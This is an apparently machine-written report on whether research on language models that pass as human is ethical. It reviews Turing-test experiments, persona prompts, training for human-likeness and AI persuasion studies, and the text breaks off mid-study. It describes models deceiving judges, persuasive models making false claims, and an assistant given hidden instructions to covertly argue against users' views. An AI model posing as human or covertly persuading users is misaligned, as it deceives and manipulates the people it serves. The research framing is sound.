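# Is it ethical to continue research on language models that can pass as human, given how they can be misused?

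## The question and the argument for stopping

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. In typed conversation, people can mistake the best current models for humans. Teachers, therapists and translators have uses for these models, but people can also use them to invent political supporters or cheat strangers out of their savings. In this report, a model passes as human when readers who cannot see the author judge it human about as often as they judge real people human, in conversation or in writing.

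The ethical question is whether researchers are justified in extending language models' ability to pass as human and in publishing how they did it, and whether the possibility of misuse is enough by itself to justify restricting their work. Misuse here means deliberately using a model to deceive, manipulate or defraud, as distinct from accidents and side effects. Physicists faced similar questions over nuclear fission, and biologists over the engineering of dangerous viruses. Unlike those technologies, language models are already available to anyone with an internet connection.

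### How a language model works

A language model contains layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight, or parameter. A large model has billions of weights. Developers feed the model text rather than writing rules of grammar into it, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions.

The training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the sentence "The parcel arrived two days late". After the first five words, a half-trained model might give the token "late" a probability of 0.4. The algorithm computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty here is 0.92. The algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. If p rises to 0.7, the penalty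 falls to 0.36. Over billions or trillions of examples, these shifts produce a program that can reproduce spelling, grammar, tone and many facts. The program writes by drawing a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

Developers call this stage pre-training and its product a base model. A base model continues whatever text it gets. If that text is the opening of a quarrel on a web forum, the model will carry on the quarrel in the same bad temper. It sounds like a person by default because most of its training text came from people. A second stage, post-training, produces the courteous assistant that introduces itself as an AI. Developers train the model further on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the algorithm rewards the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning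 is the general name for further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text.

Most users steer a model through a prompt, the text they type in, without changing its weights. The company that runs a chatbot usually puts its own standing instructions before the user's text. A persona prompt tells the model to speak as a particular invented person, such as a bored nineteen-year-old who types in lower case. Writing one takes minutes and requires no technical training.

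Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developers cannot recall open weights after release, users can more easily remove the safeguards, and nobody monitors what happens on a private machine. Open weights also let poorly funded groups study and use models that they could never build. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger one. A government could find and supervise the few organisations that build leading systems much more easily than everyone who can fine-tune a model.

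### From the imitation game to the chatbot

Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass as human when only a handful of digital computers existed. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room puts typed questions to a man and a woman. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Scholars still disagree about how to score the game. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some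 take the 70 per cent as the pass mark, while others require the machine to beat chance at persuading the interrogator that it is the human. Recent models have met some versions of the standard, and the next section discusses what those results mean.

Turing had no conversational program to test. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first chatbot between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. He named it ELIZA, after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller who learns to speak like a duchess in Shaw's *Pygmalion*.

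Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how the program works, hoping that readers would stop marvelling at it. The program scans a typed sentence for keywords, matches the sentence against patterns attached to a keyword, and fills in a reply template attached to the matching pattern. One pattern fits any sentence that contains "you" and later "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program puts the word between them into a template and replies "What makes you think I hate you". When it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. Because the program has no knowledge of the world, Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a psychotherapist, one of the few people who can profess ignorance without looking foolish. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has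 a reason. Any insight that users found in ELIZA was, in Weizenbaum's words, "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

Weizenbaum had not expected people to contribute so much. His secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. The attachment that troubled him therefore did not depend on mistaking the machine for a person. *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, an online account of the episode, quotes his later reflection that a very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A note in *Lapham's Quarterly* beside a transcript from his *Talking Cure* describes his alarm at how attached users became, and his caution against relying on artificial intelligence in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He came to think that some research should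 not be done at all.

For decades afterwards, most chatbots ran on hand-written rules like ELIZA's. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It could continue a news report or a fantasy story in a matching style without being trained specifically for either. OpenAI held back the largest version for some months because it feared misuse. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which let people use a later model, trained for conversation, through a simple chat window. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems.

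Further research on language models that can pass as human would extend an ability that is already in wide use. A fair assessment therefore has to consider the research's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

### What "continuing research" covers

"Continuing research" covers four separate activities: making models converse better, making them seem more human, publishing the methods or the weights, and testing models on people. Someone could object to one of these without objecting to the others.

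Making a model better at conversation is a different aim from making it seem human, and the two sometimes conflict. A model converses better when it keeps track of a long exchange, understands a question with half the words missing, or answers as accurately in Finnish as in English. In a sample exchange in Turing's paper, a player of the imitation game is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721, but the delay and the small error help the player pass as human. Typing delays, spelling mistakes and an invented childhood are modern equivalents. The two aims also overlap, since tact, memory and sensitivity to register improve both a tutor and an impostor, so a rule against work on human-likeness would restrict some ordinary work on quality.

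A paper that reports a result shows readers that something is possible. Publishing the prompts and code as well shows them how to do it, and releasing the weights gives them a working model. Testing models on people need not improve any model. Researchers may ask volunteers to chat and guess whether they are talking to a person or a model, or may post a model's comments among people who don't know they are in an experiment. Both methods show how easily people are deceived, and regulators and fraudsters can each use that knowledge.

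The power to decide is also divided among many groups. Academics choose their research problems within the limits of their grants. A company's managers choose what to train and release, and a researcher who disagrees can argue or leave. Funders shape whole fields. Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, recall that workshops funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, were formative for natural language processing in the 1990s, and that some scholars refuse military money on moral grounds. Journals and conferences decide what they will print, but they can't stop a laboratory from posting model weights on its own website. University ethics boards decide on experiments with human subjects, but in machine learning they seldom look beyond those subjects to the wider effects of the work, as Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) point out in *Thorny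 Roses*. States can legislate, and they also fund much of the research.

Work inside a private company may face no outside check except the law. It doesn't need grant funding or journal publication, and it may not need an ethics board's approval if it involves no human subjects.

Restricting research means any limit on doing, funding, publishing or sharing it, and the limits range from mild to severe. A researcher can drop a project or leave a persona prompt out of a paper. Professional bodies can adopt codes of conduct, funders can attach conditions, and journals can require a review of likely misuse. A laboratory can release a model in stages, publishing smaller versions first and larger ones later while it watches for misuse, or it can keep the weights private and give only vetted users access. A state can go further and require a licence, forbid publication of certain results or ban a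 line of work. People who want the research to "stop" may have any of these in mind. Justifying a criminal penalty would take much stronger evidence than justifying leaving a prompt out of a paper.

### What dual use means

Writers usually describe such research as "dual use", a phrase they use in at least four ways. The oldest comes from trade law. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Calling something dual-use in this sense is not a criticism. A government may be pleased to get a civilian and a military product from one budget, and may only want to keep a rival from buying it.

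Bioethicists gave the term "dual use" a moral sense. They call research dual-use if it can both benefit people and harm them in ways that involve weapons, usually weapons of mass destruction. The standard examples are experiments on pathogens, done to control pests or develop vaccines, that could also help someone make a biological weapon. Restricting the category to weapons keeps it small enough to regulate, but leaves out nearly everything a language model could do by passing as human.

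Computer scientists who study language use the term more broadly. Hovy and Spruit introduced it to their field for research that is not meant to cause harm but has "unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". One of their examples is the analysis of writing style, which can identify the author of a historical text but also an anonymous political dissident. They also note that the same techniques can both detect and generate fake reviews.

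Kaffee and colleagues thought this too loose because it does not focus on deliberate abuse. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts developed without harmful intent. This excludes unintended secondary harms, such as gender bias in translation software, and tasks whose main use is harmful. They had earlier asked 48 professionals in the field about a looser wording, and although 56 per cent accepted it, most found it vague.

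To see how far apart these definitions are, suppose a university group builds a model that turns a shopper's rough notes into a readable product review, and publishes the weights. The table lists three possible consequences, and a fourth case in which the tool has a different origin.

| Case | Civil and military | Weapons | Hovy and Spruit | Kaffee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller posts thousands of reviews by invented customers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
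| An honest shopper's review credits a heater with a safety switch it lacks, and a buyer is hurt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An army's propaganda unit retrains the tool to write as invented local residents | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| A marketing firm builds the tool from the start to fake reviews | Yes | No | No | No |

The answer in the European column is yes in every row because that definition classifies items, not what people do with them, and an army could use the university's tool or the marketing firm's. The "probably" is there because Kaffee and colleagues distinguish violence, which is harm done without permission, from sanction, which those in power consider justified, and count only violence as harm. A propaganda unit acting on orders might therefore fall outside their definition, at least in the eyes of its own government. They are unlikely to have wanted that result, since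 their checklist for researchers includes specific questions about military applications and state surveillance. The marketing firm falls outside both of the computer scientists' definitions because harm is the purpose of its work, which makes it worse than dual use.

The narrower definition of dual use is more useful for a question about misuse, because the wide one covers too much. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, used the wide definition in a survey of specialists in computer-written text, and the 23 replies ranged from disinformation and phishing to the water consumption of data centres. Van Miltenburg declined to count the poor treatment of workers who rate models' answers, because researchers control this and the label "dual use" would reduce their responsibility for it. That reasoning is sound, and it also applies to several other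 items in the replies.

One respondent called the exercise ridiculous, because matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink can also do harm in inventive hands. Van Miltenburg replied that academics hold a privileged position and ought to think about their influence on society. That is true, but it doesn't explain how a language model differs from a hammer. A threshold of severity draws that distinction better. From here on, work is dual use if it is done for good ends but others can turn it to seriously harmful ones. A single flattering review of a toaster falls below this threshold, but thousands of them for a heater that catches fire would meet it. Dual use is a property of the work, while misuse is something people do with it, so research can be dual use even if no one misuses it for decades, or ever.

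### The argument in six premises

Many people in the field have some sympathy with the case for stopping. Kaffee and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 59 per cent of researchers agreed that it is unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse. Researchers are less strict in practice. In Kaffee and colleagues' own survey, which probably attracted people interested in the subject, the largest group of respondents, 31.8 per cent, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work.

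A feeling that the work is dangerous does not yet amount to a reason to restrict it. The full argument needs six premises:

1. The research makes it easier to run machines that pass as human.
2. Some people will use such machines to do serious harm.
3. The benefits of the research do not outweigh that harm.
4. Restricting the research would prevent much of the harm.
5. No milder measure would do.
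6. Those who do or govern research have a duty to prevent such harm.

If all six premises are true, those who do or govern the research ought to restrict it. Premises 1 and 2 together roughly mean that the research is dual use and that someone will misuse it. Both claims are also true of telephones and cheap printing, so they aren't enough to justify restriction, though people often argue as if they were.

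Premise 3 should compare only the benefits and harms that the research adds to what ChatGPT already makes possible. Premise 4 depends on replaceability, the likelihood that others would soon produce the same result if one researcher held back. It can be false even if the first three premises are true, in which case the research may be regrettable and restricting it may be pointless. Someone who rejects only premise 5 should support whatever milder measure would work, perhaps disclosure, which means telling people when they are talking to a machine or reading text it wrote. Premise 6 is the only purely moral one, so someone could accept every factual claim on the list and still reject it, holding that the blame for a fraud belongs to the fraudster.

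The strength of the premises also depends on the activity. Better persona prompts make it easier to run a machine that passes as human, so premise 1 holds for them, but anyone can write such a prompt in an afternoon, so premise 4 looks weak. Restricting open weights works only if the restriction comes before their release. Experiments that only measure how often people mistake a model for a person give premise 1 little support. Most of the benefits to be weighed under premise 3 come from making models converse better, which is also the activity that companies have the strongest commercial reasons to continue.

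Later sections evaluate each premise in order. They then discuss deception and consent, which would remain grounds for objecting to the research even if nobody misused it.

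## What it means for a model to pass as human

Premise 1 is that the research makes it easier to run machines that pass as human. Experimenters now know fairly well how often models can do this in typed conversation. They know less about where the ability comes from, which matters more for the ethics because any restriction has to apply to a particular kind of research.

### Reading, chatting and comparing

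A model passes as human most easily when people only read what it wrote, as they do with a product review or a quarrel on a forum. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 109 students each read 50 of 500 transcripts from an earlier online Turing test and decided whether the hidden speaker was a person or a program. They were right 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for the people who had held the conversations. The students judged the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 78 per cent of its transcripts, and real people to be human in only 58 per cent of theirs. The students were undergraduates and the original questioners came from social media, so being unable to ask questions may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

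In a two-party test, the judge chats with one hidden partner, can ask it questions, and then decides whether it was a person. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran this as a public online game. With the best prompt tried, GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7 per cent of its games, compared with 20 per cent for the older GPT-3.5, 22 per cent for Weizenbaum's ELIZA and 66 per cent for real people. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, summarise the largest game of this kind, in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats and recognised the bots 60 per cent of the time.

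*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled test with five-minute chats, in which judges identified GPT-4 as human 54 per cent of the time and real people as human 67 per cent of the time. The title's claim is based on comparing GPT-4's 54 per cent with the 50 per cent expected by chance, but judges still identified GPT-4 as human less often than they did real people.

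The two-party design makes this confusion more likely. The judge can compare the partner only with a mental picture of how people type, and doesn't know how many of the partners are machines. If a trusting judge calls nine partners in ten human, whatever they write, every machine would pass 90 per cent of the time with that judge.

In Turing's three-party test, the judge questions a person and a machine side by side, knows that there is one of each, and has to say which is which. This removes the advantage a machine gets from a trusting judge, who can't accept the machine as human without rejecting the person. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, so at 50 per cent judges pick it as often as they pick the person. Having a real person there for comparison also makes the test harder for the machine to pass. In three-party tests of older language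 models, judges spotted the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

### The San Diego experiments

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. These 284 people played 1,023 games. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge had up to five minutes to question a human and a machine on a split screen that looked like a messaging app. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that instant answers would not give it away. The median game length was eight messages and 4.2 minutes. Jones and Bergen first reported these games in a 2025 preprint.

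Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, an open-weight model, each with two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules, recent news and some local knowledge. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

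GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona prompt and 36 per cent with the minimal prompt. LLaMa won 56 per cent with the persona prompt and 38 per cent with the minimal one. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about the latest slang or lunch spots on campus. With the persona prompt, LLaMa won 45 per cent of its games against the students and 65 per cent against the Prolific participants. GPT-4.5 won 69 per cent even against the students.

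Judges who guessed at random would also produce a win rate of 50 per cent, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, as a check. ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games, well below chance, so the judges were paying enough attention to catch a weak program. Some of the judges it fooled had decided that an AI would not be so rude. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-4, won only 21 per cent with the minimal prompt, no better than ELIZA.

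A machine can seem human more often than real people do, because a judge can only compare each partner with an idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a particular person does. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing mistake. The model had been told to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old, while the human partners had not been given a persona. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched the model if they had been given the same instruction.

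Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with games fixed at fifteen minutes. 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent. LLaMa had won 65 per cent against Prolific participants in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped the judges somewhat, but they still did no better than guessing. The replication left out the minimal prompt, so it did not test whether a model without a persona would do worse over a longer conversation.

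### Why other tests came out differently

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They put the judge and the human contestant in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, set no time limit and used GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. Judges identified it in 36 of 37 games. As a benchmark, the team also staged Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games. GPT-4-Turbo failed badly if passing means fooling judges as often as the man does.

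Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain why machines passed earlier tests, since their own judges took 14 minutes on average to identify the machine. Their data provide little support for this. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and the judge was right in all four games that ended within five minutes. The San Diego replication supports the explanation slightly more, since LLaMa did worse against Prolific participants at fifteen minutes than at five, but even at fifteen minutes the judges did no better than chance.

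The model and its prompt are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and Temtsin and colleagues prompted it to use formal language, make frequent grammatical errors and limit its answers to two sentences. The San Diego judges, who relied on casual style as a cue, might also have recognised such a character as a machine. They identified GPT-4o with the minimal prompt as a machine in 79 per cent of its games. However, Temtsin and colleagues changed the model, the prompt, the setting and the time limit all at once, so they could not measure how much each contributed.

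A Finnish experiment has since shown that a model can pass when games have no time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, which has far less training text than English and a wide gap between its formal and spoken forms. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that the judges would beat chance, but of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

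Sixteen judges, across 23 exchanges, cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that their partner was human. They were right twice and wrong fifteen times. Judges who probed for known weaknesses of language models did somewhat better. The two San Diego groups had also done best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its previous instructions, though few of them tried this.

The Finnish result is weaker than the San Diego one. Its 36 games are too few to rule out the possibility that judges can be right about two-thirds of the time. Segersven and Henttonen also didn't include ELIZA to check that the judges were trying, although random guessing would not have made them so consistently wrong about colloquial language. Their software gave the model an approximate length for each answer, based on the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

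| Three-party test | Machine and instructions | Time | Judges | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first games | GPT-4.5, persona prompt | Up to 5 minutes | Students and paid online participants | 27% of 254 |
| Jones and Bergen, first games | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | Up to 5 minutes | Students and paid online participants | 44% of 247 |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | GPT-5, persona prompt | 15 minutes | Paid online participants | 41% of 150 |
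| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, told to write formally | No limit, average 14 minutes | University members, none from computer science or philosophy | 97% of 37 |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, role prompt written by the model | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | Volunteers from a Finnish university's database | 47% of 36 |

All these models are now well behind the best, so GPT-4-Turbo's failure is poor evidence about current systems. The passes still set a minimum for what people can do with a model today, since anyone with enough computing power can download LLaMa-3.1-405B and give it a persona. Newer models aren't necessarily more convincing. GPT-5 won a smaller share of its games than GPT-4.5 had, though in longer conversations and against different people.

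None of these results necessarily applies to other forms of impersonation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that speak aloud, human judges classified about 73 per cent of spoken dialogues correctly. Imitating a particular person is a different problem. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and asked the author's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. That result can't be distinguished from guessing, but 20 rounds are too few to establish that the system passes.

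### Where the ability comes from

In San Diego, the same models passed or failed depending on whether they were given a few extra instructions. General fluency also mattered. In the 2023 online game, GPT-3.5 also had prompts telling it how to behave, but it did no better than ELIZA. Passing seems to need both a capable model and a description of someone to play, and nobody built GPT-4.5 or LLaMa to win Turing tests.

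In UC San Diego's May 2026 press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that takes. The Finnish experiment suggests that this gap has narrowed. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona. They described the experiment to it in a few sentences and asked for a prompt, and it produced one for a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets details, avoids lists and doesn't keep offering friendly validation. The model may have learned some of this from published research on Turing tests. Either way, someone who wants a persona prompt no longer needs a researcher to write it.

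This makes passing as human look like a by-product of conversational skill. Some researchers do pursue it as an aim in itself, however. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, trained models to seem more human, partly so that they could play patients for clinicians to practise on. They started with 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego transcripts and had GPT-5 list the features that separated the person from the machine in each pair. After merging duplicates and dropping the weakest, they had 16 statements, such as "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining." A model then rates how well each statement fits a new conversation, from 1 to 5, and a formula turns the ratings into a score:

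score = A₁W₁ + A₂W₂ + … + A₁₆W₁₆ + b

Each A is a rating, each W is a weight fitted to the transcripts, and b is a constant. Brevity has the largest weight, 1.37, so raising a conversation's brevity rating from 2 to 4 adds about 2.7 points. The weight for small typing mistakes and informal grammar is 0.71.

Hasan and colleagues then generated conversations with invented patients, scored them, and trained seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. The final training of all seven took 48.5 hours of processor time. In the test, 69 people played doctors, chatted with two of three chatbots at a time and chose the one that seemed more human. Training modestly raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open model, from 54 to 62 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini scored 34 per cent. The participants chatted only with chatbots, so the experiment shows that training can make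 a chatbot seem more human, but not that the chatbot passes as human.

Human-likeness and competence did not rise together in this work. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones did not gain more in human-likeness than the smaller ones. Scores on two tests of emotional intelligence rose for some small models but hardly changed for the large ones.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found a similar separation with a program as the judge. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to social media posts and trained a classifier to tell these from real users' replies. Even after they tuned the models to sound more human, the classifier was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Base models were harder to detect than post-trained models, and a Llama model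 with 70 billion weights was no harder to detect than one with 8 billion. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise reports that a base model came closest to human style. Post-training makes a model far more useful as an assistant, but in these comparisons it made the model's writing less like ordinary human writing.

Pagan and colleagues also describe a trade-off between sounding human and preserving meaning. When they picked the replies that were hardest to detect, those replies had less in common with what the real user had written. This is a problem for social scientists who want to simulate particular people. It matters less to a tutor, who doesn't need to reproduce someone else's opinion, and would matter very little to a fraudster.

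### Making models less human-like

Other researchers are trying to make language models seem less human. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) catalogues the wording that leads readers to see a program as a person, and *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) collects ways to change it. Participants in the *Dehumanizing Machines* study saw grammatical and factual errors as human, so correcting errors can make an AI tutor both better and less human-like.

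*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduces a measure of human-like tone. It uses GPT-2 to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" and after "It said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. "Hello!" scores above zero because people usually say it, while computer code scores below zero.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples, including large sets of answers that users had compared. Overall, users slightly preferred the less human-like answers, but for greetings they preferred the more human-like ones. Some found phrases such as "happy to help" wordy, and some disliked a machine claiming to have feelings. The team then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs in which users had preferred the less human-like answer. Its tone became less human-like and its overall score on a standard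 benchmark rose, but its score on the casual chat section fell. In a direct comparison, readers preferred the retrained model for 40 per cent of prompts and the original for 36 per cent, not a significant difference.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the human-like tone of chatbots to post-training. This is consistent with the finding that post-training makes models easier to detect, because the two groups measured different things. A chatbot that opens with "I'm so happy to help!" scores high with Cheng and colleagues because it has the tone of a person speaking, but the same line would reveal it as a machine in a Turing test. Making assistants less chummy might therefore reduce users' attachment to them without stopping a model with a persona prompt from passing as human.

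### Which research could stop

Premise 1 is most clearly true of training that aims at human-likeness for its own sake. Researchers could stop this work without making models worse at translation, explanation or following a long conversation. Stopping would mainly hurt uses that need a simulated person, such as practice patients. Hasan and colleagues published their code, data and best weights, and they acknowledge that there is "no direct way to prevent an intentional misuse". Someone who wanted to slow the spread of machines that pass as human could reasonably start by limiting releases like this one, though a persona prompt already achieves much of the same effect without any training.

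Researchers could stop work on persona prompts just as easily, but this would achieve little now that a model can write its own. General conversational ability is the hardest to give up. In the 2023 game, GPT-3.5 fooled 20 per cent of judges and GPT-4 fooled about 50 per cent, and the progress behind that increase also made the model a better assistant. No one has shown how to keep those improvements while removing the ability to play a convincing person on request.

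Turing tests can end up helping to improve models. Hasan and colleagues built their scoring formula from transcripts that Jones and Bergen had released, so data collected to measure deception became material for training more human-like models. Experimenters could publish win rates and judges' mistakes but share full transcripts only with researchers who ask for them. This would slow independent checking, but the public would still be warned that models can pass as human.

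Research on making models less human-like can continue even if all work on making them more human-like stops, but its methods can also be reversed. Cheng and colleagues use pairs of answers to train a model to favour the less human-like one. Anyone with their published code could swap the labels and train a model to favour the more human-like one.

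## How much harm comes from misuse

Premise 2 is that some people will use machines that pass as human to do serious harm. Companies that sell access to models regularly catch customers trying, but the amount of harm that results is much less certain. Experiments can measure how far a model shifts a volunteer's opinion in fifteen minutes, and investigators can describe what a propagandist asked a model to write, but neither can show how many people changed their vote or lost their savings because of a model.

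### What makes a model persuasive

The best experiments are on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

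A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. When the team contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. Conversational ability therefore adds to the risk already posed by machine-written leaflets.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to supply evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, were less effective than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Across the different instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion.

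Personal information about the people they were trying to persuade helped the models surprisingly little. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age and political party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The researchers did not test richer material, such as years of private messages, which might help more.

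Extra training aimed at persuasion helped more, especially with small models. It raised the effect of an open model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a strong persuader without going through a company that might refuse or ban them.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Automated fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it was told to supply evidence and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. Telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds. A propagandist would gain little by telling a model to lie, but would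 also have no reason to prevent it from making false claims.

### Machines against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three measured opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth measured charitable donations. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, who helped choose the questions and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best performers could win £1,000.

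| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

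The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. Without these limits, the AI produced 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds. With the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the difference between the AI and the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

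Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. They rated the slower, terser AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but its arguments nearly 12 points weaker. Hasan and colleagues had likewise found that brevity was the strongest sign of a human speaker. In a live chat, then, a machine that poses as a person has to give up much of what makes it more persuasive than people.

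That is only partly reassuring. The restricted AI still did as well as coached international debaters, and anyone can run thousands of copies at once. An AI passing as human may also give up less of its lead outside live chat. Readers can't tell how long an email or forum post took to write, and they expect some of them to be long. Because the experiment restricted length and speed together, it can't show how much of its lead an AI would keep if it wrote at length but waited an hour before sending.

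Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which can't be distinguished from zero. A propagandist who wanted to win an election would have to hold the conversations shortly before it or repeat them, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

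### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to discuss politics for pay, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. One group kept the ordinary assistant. A second group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

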